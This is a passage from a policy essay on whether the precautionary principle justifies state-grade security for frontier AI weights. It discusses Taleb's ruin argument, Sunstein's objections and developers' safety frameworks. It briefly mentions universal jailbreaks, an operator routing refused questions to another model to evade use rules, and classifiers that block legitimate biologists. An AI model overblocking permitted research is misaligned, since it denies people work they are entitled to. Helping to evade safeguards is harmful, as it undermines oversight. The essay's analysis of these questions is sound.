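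The remaining premise, the third, is the strong principle itself. Because it requires so little evidence, most of the factual premises are easy to grant, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether that low standard is right. Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids its own remedy is one reason to doubt it. But there is also a serious argument that, for some harms, a possibility should be enough to justify precaution.

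### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the best-developed defence of a strong principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under their principle, an activity suspected of causing severe harm to the public should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe. They restrict it to harms that are systemic, meaning they spread through the whole system, and that could end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Their extreme case is human extinction. For all other harms they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

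Their reasoning begins with a gambler. A gambler who loses part of his money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot play again. If each round has a small probability *p* of ruin, and the rounds are independent, the probability of ruin within *n* rounds is

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of ruin in each round, *p*, is one in ten thousand, a single round looks harmless. But the reasoning that justifies one round also justifies the next, and the probability of ruin rises to about 63 per cent after 10,000 rounds and above 99 per cent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

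They also argue that ordinary benefits cannot offset such a risk. Destroying all of humanity is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it also prevents all future generations. They count harm that lasts for all future time as infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Someone who is unsure whether the probability is zero has to allow that it might be positive, so scepticism about scientific models is a reason for more caution.

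Each poorly guarded frontier model adds another chance of ruin. Suppose developers trained 50 such models a year, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leading, through theft, to the end of humanity. After a century the probability of ruin would be about 39 per cent, a risk that no benefit from faster products would justify.

Whether a pandemic counts as ruin is less clear. Taleb and colleagues sort risks by whether the harm is local or systemic and whether its distribution has thin or *fat tails*. Human weight has thin tails because nobody weighs more than about ten times the average adult, while wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The principle applies where the harm is systemic and the tails are fat, and pandemics are among their examples of fat tails in a tightly connected world.

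Later work supports this part of the classification. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied the death tolls of epidemics over the past 2,500 years with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events. They found extremely fat tails. In a simple version of the pattern, the chance that a pandemic kills more than *x* people is

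P(X > x) = L · x^(−α)

where *L* is a constant and α measures how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts α clearly below 1. If α were 0.5, for example, a tenfold rise in the death toll would make a pandemic only about three times rarer. Larger pandemics would then contribute more to the average than smaller ones, and an average taken from past data would tell planners little about what to expect. Taleb's advice is not to base decisions about such risks on the expected average.

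A pandemic is therefore systemic and fat-tailed, but few pandemics would be ruin in the sense that Taleb and colleagues require. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, which later recovered. Only a disease that killed everyone, or ended civilisation for good, would meet the definition. Cirillo and Taleb see a "potentially existential risk" in the data but also call it "large yet finite", since a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are. A designed pathogen might be worse than anything in the historical record. Taleb and colleagues observe that diseases tend to become less lethal as they adapt to their hosts, so those that have just crossed from animals to humans are more dangerous. An engineered agent would also lack that history of adaptation. It is much harder to tell whether a stolen model could help anyone make an agent capable of causing extinction than whether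 it could help them make a known weapon, and no public evidence comes close to answering the first question.

Many biological weapons fall clearly outside the definition. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and anthrax ordinarily does not either. An attack with either could kill a great many people, but the harm would stay roughly where the attacker caused it. By Taleb and colleagues' standard, such weapons call for careful risk management, as does nuclear power on a limited scale. The argument from ruin thus supports guarding weights against a small part of the biological danger, and its strength depends on how likely one thinks that part is.

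Even there, it does not easily settle which level of security to choose. If ruin is infinitely bad and both SL3 and SL5 leave some chance of it, the expected loss is infinite under both, and the calculation cannot show that SL5 is better. Supporters can avoid this by comparing probabilities of ruin instead of expected losses. SL5 is then preferable if it lowers the probability at all, whatever its cost. But the same reasoning supports every other measure that lowers the probability, and the developer still has to choose among them.

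The gambling calculation also assumes that the danger per round stays the same. If better vaccines and outbreak detection halved the yearly risk each year, the 50 models a year in the example would carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, however long the training continued. The risk might also rise as models improve. The formula gives a good reason to worry about a constant risk, but it does not show that the risk here is constant.

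The remedies that Taleb and colleagues recommend only partly favour state-grade security. They support barriers that stop a shock from spreading, and an enclave around a set of weights can fairly be described as one. But they warn against adding new structure to ward off a threat, because it may create systemic risks of its own, and they think it is often wiser to reduce the activity that produces the threat. Followed closely, that advice favours training fewer dangerous models over building highly secure facilities for them.

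The timing of precautions gives supporters of security a better argument. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a later paper by Taleb and others, attributes Covid-19 lockdowns to the neglect of early border checks and quarantine for travellers. Lockdowns could help for a while, but they were very expensive and severely restricted freedom. Guarding weights is an early precaution, like border checks. After a leak, not even an equivalent of a lockdown is available, because nobody can recall a copied file.

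### The threshold problem

Restricting the principle to ruin narrows which harms count but hardly raises the standard of evidence. Taleb and colleagues say the essential question is whether global harm is possible, and they apply their principle to genetically modified crops, arguing that the crops' effects could spread everywhere and that nobody understands them well. Readers who think those crops are reasonably safe will see this as a warning about how broadly the method applies.

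The threshold problem, as Turner and Hartzell call it, is how much evidence it takes before an activity counts as a threat. If it is enough that harm "cannot be ruled out", almost every activity counts. Nobody can rule out that a stolen model will help an attacker shut down a power grid or develop a chemical weapon. Nor can anyone rule out that someone will make a weapon with help from an open-weight model already on thousands of computers, a university course in virology, a laboratory robot, a DNA synthesiser or a search engine. A developer that had to guard against every harm it could not exclude would need state-grade security for its small models as well as its largest, and for its staff's laptops.

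Manson attacked the extreme version of this idea, which he called the catastrophe principle. According to Turner and Hartzell, he compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But for all anyone knows, a god might punish those who believe out of prudence. Likewise, a precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe, so the bare possibility of catastrophe is as much a reason to reject the precaution as to take it.

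Requiring stronger evidence also has a drawback. Turner and Hartzell note that a principle that demands good evidence of a threat no longer applies in the uncertain cases it was invented for. If a government required a clear positive result from a laboratory trial before treating stolen weights as a threat, the Cambridge trial would have ruled out precaution, even though it was too small to settle the question.

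The difficulty also arises with AI as a whole. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas at Austin, asks whether the precautionary principle helps people judge AI development and answers "Probably not." In its view, the possible harms are large enough, but experts disagree so sharply about how likely they are that the evidence may not reach any reasonable threshold. That conclusion is harder to defend for model weights, because the steps from theft to attack are identifiable and researchers can study some of them, even if they have not yet studied the last ones.

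Any workable threshold has to lie somewhere between bare possibility and proof. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are attempts to set one by tying stricter protection to what a model can do rather than to any harm someone can imagine. But because they are thresholds of capability, a model can reach CB-1 without an attack being likely. The company that sells the model also makes the judgement.

### The weak argument

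The weak argument for state-grade security has fewer controversial premises:

1. The theft of frontier weights threatens serious or irreversible harm.
2. Scientists are not certain that the harm would follow.
3. Lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against a serious threat.
4. State-grade security is cost-effective protection against this threat.
5. Therefore uncertainty is no reason to put off state-grade security.

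The claim that weight theft threatens serious harm is reasonable, though open to dispute, and the harm is clearly uncertain. Few people reject the weak principle, and even Sunstein writes that no reasonable person could object to the weakest versions. He compares this kind of precaution to insurance, and points out that governments spend large sums against terrorism even where any one attack is unlikely.

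The weak principle is useful because people argue that uncertainty justifies waiting. A developer might say that expensive security should wait for a better trial than the Cambridge one. Under the principle, that is a bad argument, and a government would not need to point to a successful attack, or even a conclusive trial, before requiring stronger security.

But Principle 15 rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions at all can comply perfectly with the Rio text by giving a different reason. Principle 15 would allow an AI company to reject SL5 on the grounds that it costs too much, that the necessary chips do not exist, or that a slower rival would overtake it, even if these are poor reasons.

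The whole dispute then moves to whether state-grade security is cost-effective, and the weak principle gives no help with that. An invented example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL5 costs an extra $1 billion for a model and cuts the chance that a state steals it from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose also that an attack would kill a million people. The value of the extra security depends on the chance that a theft leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened:

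| Chance that a theft leads to an extra attack | Expected lives saved by SL5 | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 180 | about $5.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | about $560 million |

American regulators often accept costs of around $10 million for each life that a rule is expected to save. By that standard, SL5 is well worth its cost in the first row and far too expensive in the second, and public evidence doesn't show which row is closer to the truth. SL5 is worth less if a public model with the same abilities would appear a few months later, because the theft would then be less likely to cause an extra attack. It is worth more if the stolen model could also help attackers in other ways, such as breaking into computer networks. A full account would also include any risks that the security itself creates.

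SL3 is easier to justify because much of it is ordinary good practice that companies have commercial reasons to want. Someone who doubts that AI has much to do with biological weapons can still agree that a frontier developer should finish implementing SL3. They can also reject SL5 without abandoning the weak principle, because they only have to deny that the extra protection is worth its cost. SL4 is harder to justify than SL3 but easier than SL5.

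The principle is more useful for measures with long lead times, because it is about postponement. A company can usually tighten its access rules within weeks, so it loses little by waiting a month for better evidence, but buildings and chips take years. A company that waited to choose a suitable site, or to ask its chip suppliers for stronger protection, until biologists had settled how much a model helps an attacker might get the answer too late to use it. These preparations cost much less than running every model at SL5, so it is easier to show that they are cost-effective while the evidence is still poor.

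## Have developers and governments acted on precaution, and did they choose state-grade security?

Since 2025, developers have acted several times on unproven risks, mostly biological, but they have not committed to state-grade security. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened protection of their model weights while still unsure whether their models could help anyone make a weapon, and they were mainly guarding against terrorists and other non-state groups. Lawmakers in Europe and California now expect developers to protect their weights or explain how they do so, but do not require security strong enough to stop a state.

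### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the first model to get those protections. Anthropic's policy at the time tied each set of protections to a capability threshold, in this case the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold was a forerunner of CB-1.

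Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The company therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It did not wait for a firmer answer because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

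The trigger resembles the strong precautionary principle because it put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic explained that the higher standard applied if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. But Anthropic only had to show that a model lacked one particular ability, as it had done for Sonnet 3.7, not that a stolen copy would be harmless in every respect. The protections it applied in case of doubt were also limited and reversible. A rule like this avoids the worst of the threshold problem.

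Part of the effort went into classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security or related matters. Its standard was to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights. These included criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, terrorist groups, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The excluded attackers are roughly those that SL4 and SL5 address.

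Anthropic's reason was that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase what such attackers could already do, and it expected further testing to confirm this. Such states probably already have trained biologists, so this is a fair answer to the fear that a state would use the model for its own weapons. It does not address the danger that the state might pass the weights on or guard them badly.

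Days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed which insiders the standard covered. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It defined sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

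The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights. This is convincing if the thief keeps the copy private, but a single employee could post the weights online for anyone to download.

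Around the time of the launch, a critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that American companies' safety policies were voluntary. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it activated ASL-3 without having worked out the next level in detail.

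### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI took similar steps that summer. In June 2025, as its models approached the level it calls High in biology, it announced stronger safeguards and additional security controls. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer, as having reached that level. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company has more than once treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

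OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits which dangers can trigger such caution. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological capabilities meet these conditions, but most harms that nobody can strictly rule out, such as a catastrophe caused by a search engine, would not.

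A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines make the thresholds more cautious than a comparison with today's alternatives would. If developers compared their models with the latest open-weight ones, each could say that its own model added little, even as AI in general made weapons easier to build. But with a fixed baseline, a model can count as High even when a free model already gives the same help, and guarding its weights would then prevent little.

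OpenAI requires a model it classifies as High to have security controls that meet a "High standard", including during development. The threshold table does not specify which thieves the controls must stop. It associates High with a risk of more frequent terrorism by non-state actors using known weapons. Controls designed for that risk would not obviously have to stop a state from stealing the weights.

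OpenAI's rule for the next level, Critical, is much stricter. A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt is close to Stewart's prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, although it applies only to models with a particular ability and ends once the company has set a standard.

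The weakness is that OpenAI decides its own standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the AI companies' safety plans, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. This matters for weights because a promise to stop until security is adequate gives little information about security if nobody has defined "adequate".

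Cybersecurity tested the framework before biology did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. This shows that a developer will sometimes accept substantial overhead as a precaution, although monitoring is not the same as weight security.

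The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly at SL2, two levels below state-grade, for models that could significantly help people with limited resources cause mass harm with chemical or biological weapons. It recommends SL4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind thus accepts the case for security against states, but like the designers of SL5, it does so on grounds other than biology.

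### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ sharply on security.

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
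| Help better-resourced teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Research projects on defence against the best-resourced attackers, and close monitoring of its own development work | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |

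Anthropic recommends state-grade security for the more dangerous biological threshold but does not promise to provide it. Its recommendations do not include SL5. The SL4 recommendation is conditional, because the level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats. If rival countries agreed on rules and could verify compliance, the recommended level might fall.

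One of Anthropic's reasons is competition. If it paused to add protection while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a better argument against pausing than against guarding weights, since preventing theft also keeps rivals from copying a developer's work. But security can slow a company too, and SL5 would probably slow it a great deal.

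Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would not trigger them. Later versions add that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

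Critics dispute how much of a retreat this was. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, argued about whether earlier versions of the policy had promised that the company would pause even if its rivals did not. One quoted an older description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed". The commenter admitted that the description did not mention acting alone, but thought it would be odd to infer an exception for cases where rivals carried on. Anthropic's own account supports the critics on the main point. In the new policy, the company describes the old one as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

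The evidence about biology was another reason for the change. When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, it explained that its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial the company supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

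In this "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic calls it, the company had been willing to apply its own safeguards, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking competitors and governments to do the same. A developer can take precautions against a mere possibility at its own expense, but it has a harder time persuading others to bear a large cost on the same evidence, especially when, as Anthropic complains, governments have come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

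The remaining reason was feasibility. Anthropic reports that it implemented ASL-3 by itself at reasonable cost, but doubts that a company could do this at higher levels. It quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise to reach SL5 alone, but a weaker reason not to set a date for SL4, which requires less and is the level Anthropic itself recommends. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely to make them easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

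Anthropic set itself research goals instead. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. This preparation is a form of precaution, but the goals are not binding, and a state that tried to steal the weights now would face only the current defences.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has also moved. In February, it covered systems that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Anthropic revised it in May to track the danger better. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers systems that can functionally substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.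 The threshold now includes weapons comparable to Covid-19 as well as worse ones.

The new wording requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. Given the help Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could offer well-resourced attackers without its safeguards, the company's June decision that the model had not reached CB-2 would have been harder to defend under the February wording, unless the weapons in question would have done less damage than that wording required. The decision made little difference to Anthropic's own security, because a model over the threshold would still get protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, and SL4 would still be a recommendation.

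### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

The preamble to the code's safety and security chapter recognises the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data. This is close to the weak form of the principle, since it does not require developers to prove that a model is safe. The preamble also does not prescribe a level of protection.

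The chapter is more specific about security. Each signatory must set a security goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop, given its models' current and expected capabilities. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The list does not name states, but a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them, after American agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation and Anthropic warned that stealing weights was becoming more attractive. The code could therefore lead to security against states if regulators read "expected" strictly. It also includes insiders in general, whereas ASL-3 leaves out the employees with the best access to the weights.

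The code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible if the aim is to stop a thief from gaining abilities that are not freely available. The exemption also means that if open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, a developer may have to guard a model closely for only that long, unless the comparison accounts for particular abilities, such as biology, in which the closed model is still ahead.

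OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code, which calls for a public summary of a company's safety and security measures. Its overview of weight security mentions encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs. These controls are sensible, but the overview does not match them to particular attackers, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI expects them to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

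### California and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a security level or list the attackers a company must be able to stop, so a developer that protected its weights only against criminals, and described those protections accurately, could comply.

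SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the companies' own policies do. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The law therefore requires developers to consider more risks but lets them decide how strong the protection should be.

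Because a developer has to follow what it publishes, a vague promise is legally safer than an ambitious one. A company whose framework committed it to SL4 by a certain date could break the law by missing that date, while a company that promised only "appropriate" controls would run little risk. Publication may still help, since customers, journalists and lawmakers can compare companies' descriptions and ask why one protects its weights less than another. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

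Members of the US House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in June 2025. As introduced, it directs the National Security Agency to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by states and other highly resourced attackers. The playbook could clarify which defences work and which of them need the government's help, a question that the designers of SL5 also leave partly open. But the bill would not require any company to follow it.

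## Why does Sunstein say that precaution defeats itself?

Putting a model behind an air gap makes it harder to steal, and perhaps also harder for safety researchers to study. Cass Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle, which he set out in a 2003 article and developed in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), rests on side effects like this one. His complaint is that the strong principle gives people no direction at all, not that it makes them too cautious. He argues that precautions create risks of their own, and the principle forbids those too.

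### The argument

By the strong principle Sunstein means a rule that demands regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He allows it a minimal test of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks that one person's worry is enough. His argument against it is short:

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, unless someone proves it safe.
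2. Doing nothing about a hazard carries such a risk.
3. Regulating the hazard, strictly or loosely, also carries such a risk.
4. Therefore the principle forbids doing nothing, forbids regulating, and forbids everything in between.

Supporters of precaution already accept that doing nothing is risky, so the dispute is about the risks of regulating. Sunstein thinks regulation can do harm in three ways. It can deprive people of benefits, as when long testing keeps a useful drug from patients who need it. It can expose them to another hazard, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. It also costs money, which can harm people's health because richer people tend to be healthier.

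Arsenic in drinking water, one of Sunstein's main examples, involves both a substitute hazard and the cost of regulation. In 2001 the American government had to decide whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst assumptions, the old limit would kill more than 100 people a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also warned that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug private wells, where the water was worse.

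Sunstein also considers deaths that the spending itself might cause. Some researchers estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7 million or so that it costs people, and others put the figure at $15 million or $50 million. On the most pessimistic estimate, a rule costing $200 million would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. The strict limit might therefore kill more people than it saved, while the loose limit might kill 100. A principle that forbids every plausible serious harm would rule out both limits and any limit between them. Sunstein accepts that the link between spending and deaths is disputed, but a strong precautionary principle applies even to disputed harms.

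The same calculation can be done for model weights. In the invented example used earlier for the weak argument, SL5 cost an extra $1 billion. That spending would cause about 138 deaths at one death per $7.25 million, or about 67 at one per $15 million. SL5 saved an expected 180 lives if one theft in 1,000 led to an extra attack, but fewer than two if one in 100,000 did. In the second case, the precaution could kill many more people than it saved. These estimates probably overstate the harm, because the spending causes deaths by lowering people's incomes, and much of the bill for SL5 would fall on investors in AI companies. According to one study that Sunstein cites, a regulation that makes the poorest fifth of the population poorer causes twice as many deaths as one that takes wealth from the richest fifth.

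Protection can be a very large intervention with dangers of its own, even though a supporter of the strong principle might not count it among the dangerous activities the principle covers. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein doubts that this was clearly justified on health grounds, since relocation itself caused anxiety, depression and suicides.

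### Why the principle seems to give advice

Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids everything, and that many people still find it a useful guide because they notice only some of the risks. The principle then seems to favor one course of action. He names five habits of mind that determine which risks people notice.

One reason people overlook the risks of precaution is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one values an equal gain. People notice the harm a new technology might do but hardly notice the benefits they never receive. In the dispute over weights, they readily see the theft of a model as a loss, but not the failure to discover a safety technique because researchers were waiting for access.

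People also tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. Sunstein cites an estimate that radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human sources. Someone who believes this might fear an engineered epidemic but think little about natural ones, even though natural diseases caused the great epidemics of history and biologists also want to use AI to fight them.

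The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade. An epidemic made with a stolen model is easier to picture than a vaccine that arrives a year late, because films and novels have supplied images of epidemics.

Probability neglect means attending to how bad an outcome would be while almost ignoring how likely it is. In one experiment, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the bad outcome was losing $20, the figures were $1 and $18. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of his argument, Sunstein (2002) describes the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. People took precautions out of proportion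 to the danger, and some of these, such as extra driving, probably increased their risk. A deliberate plague is frightening enough to have the same effect. Anyone who responds only to how frightening it is will treat a chance of one in 1,000 the same as one in 100,000, although in the SL5 example that difference separated a reasonable purchase from a very bad one.

The last habit, which Sunstein considers in a way the most important, is neglect of systems. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated poor region. Many added cattle without foreseeing overgrazing, or drilled wells without foreseeing the effects on the environment and the food supply. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps or worked out the effects of a change before making it. A security department that is accountable only for thefts is in a similar position to the participants who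 failed, because it sees the benefit of each new barrier but not the research that the barrier delays.

All this explains why people find the principle persuasive, but it does not show that their conclusions are wrong, because people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. Sunstein thinks the facts support aggressive controls on greenhouse gases, even though he suspects that some people favor them because they neglect probabilities. Likewise, the vividness of a plague is not evidence for or against state-grade security.

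### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Sunstein's examples show that precautions have side effects, without classifying those effects. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener had already done so in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy. Tumney's review, *Risk versus risk*, describes case studies in the book ranging from oestrogen therapy to recycling lead. Graham and Wiener call the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger that the measure creates or increases a *countervailing risk*. They divide countervailing risks into four kinds (offset, substitution, transfer and transformation) according to whether the harm is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

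Examples from a later article, *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998), fit all four. By 1997 American driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. That is an offset, because the airbags caused the same kind of harm they were meant to prevent, in the same group of people. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, which is largely a transfer of the risk from adults to children. Aspirin that eases a headache but upsets the stomach substitutes one complaint for another in the same patient. Cleaning up a toxic waste site may spare the neighbours a disease but injure the cleanup workers. This is a transformation, because both the harm and the people harmed change.

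For weight security, the target risk is biological harm from a stolen model. The side effects in the table are illustrations, not findings.

| Kind | Harm | People harmed | Possible side effect of guarding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Would-be thieves use open-weight models instead; scientists with less access to strong models develop fewer defences against a deliberate epidemic |
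| Substitution | Different | Same | Slower safety research makes AI accidents more likely; secrecy hides a model's dangers; races push developers to cut corners |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Countries shut out of the best models are less prepared for an attack |
| Transformation | Different | Different | Spies who cannot break into the network bribe or threaten employees |

The classification fits epidemics less well than airbags. A contagious disease can reach anyone, so the distinction between "same people" and "different people" means little unless the attack stays local or some countries have much better defences than others.

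The two offsets also differ in how much damage they could do. A thief who downloads a weaker open model instead of stealing a closed one gains less than the theft would have given him, so his switch makes the security less valuable but cannot make it do more harm than good. Lost defensive work could result in net harm, because the security may keep far more scientists than thieves from using a model.

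That loss would come mainly from restrictions on who may use a model and for what. Anthropic's classifiers already block many legitimate biologists, and the company could keep or remove them regardless of how it secured its weights. Similarly, the operator whose platform sent refused questions to a competitor's model was evading Anthropic's rules on use. Weight security would cause such losses only if it kept a model away from outside users, as the SL5 design does, or made access much more expensive. An opponent who counts every blocked question against SL4 is attributing the effects of use restrictions to weight security.

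Wiener also explains why institutions so often neglect side effects. Different agencies handle different hazards, vocal groups get more attention than quiet ones, and studying what a measure will do takes time and money. He compares regulation with medicine. The most thorough study he cites, of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, found that care caused an injury in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays and a death in about 0.5 per cent. Doctors do not respond by closing hospitals, and Wiener rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules for regulators. He wants them to seek the largest net reduction in risk, counting both the target risk and any other risks a measure increases, without spending more on analysis than it is worth.

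He also thinks regulators should look for ways to reduce both risks at once. An airbag that inflates with less force saves some children but protects some adults less well, while one that could detect whether the passenger was a child or an adult might protect both. An interface that lets researchers study a model without being able to copy its weights would be a similar improvement, if it met their research needs.

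### Is the principle incoherent as a matter of logic?

Sunstein's argument depends on facts about what regulations do. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle fails as a rule for choosing between actions even before anyone looks at the facts. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to this effect. The stronger one, as Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, presents it, shows that four conditions on a person's choices cannot all hold:

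- *Precaution.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other, as long as the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- *Total order.* Preferences rank all the available acts, without contradictions or circles.
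- *Archimedes.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but harmless one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the change.

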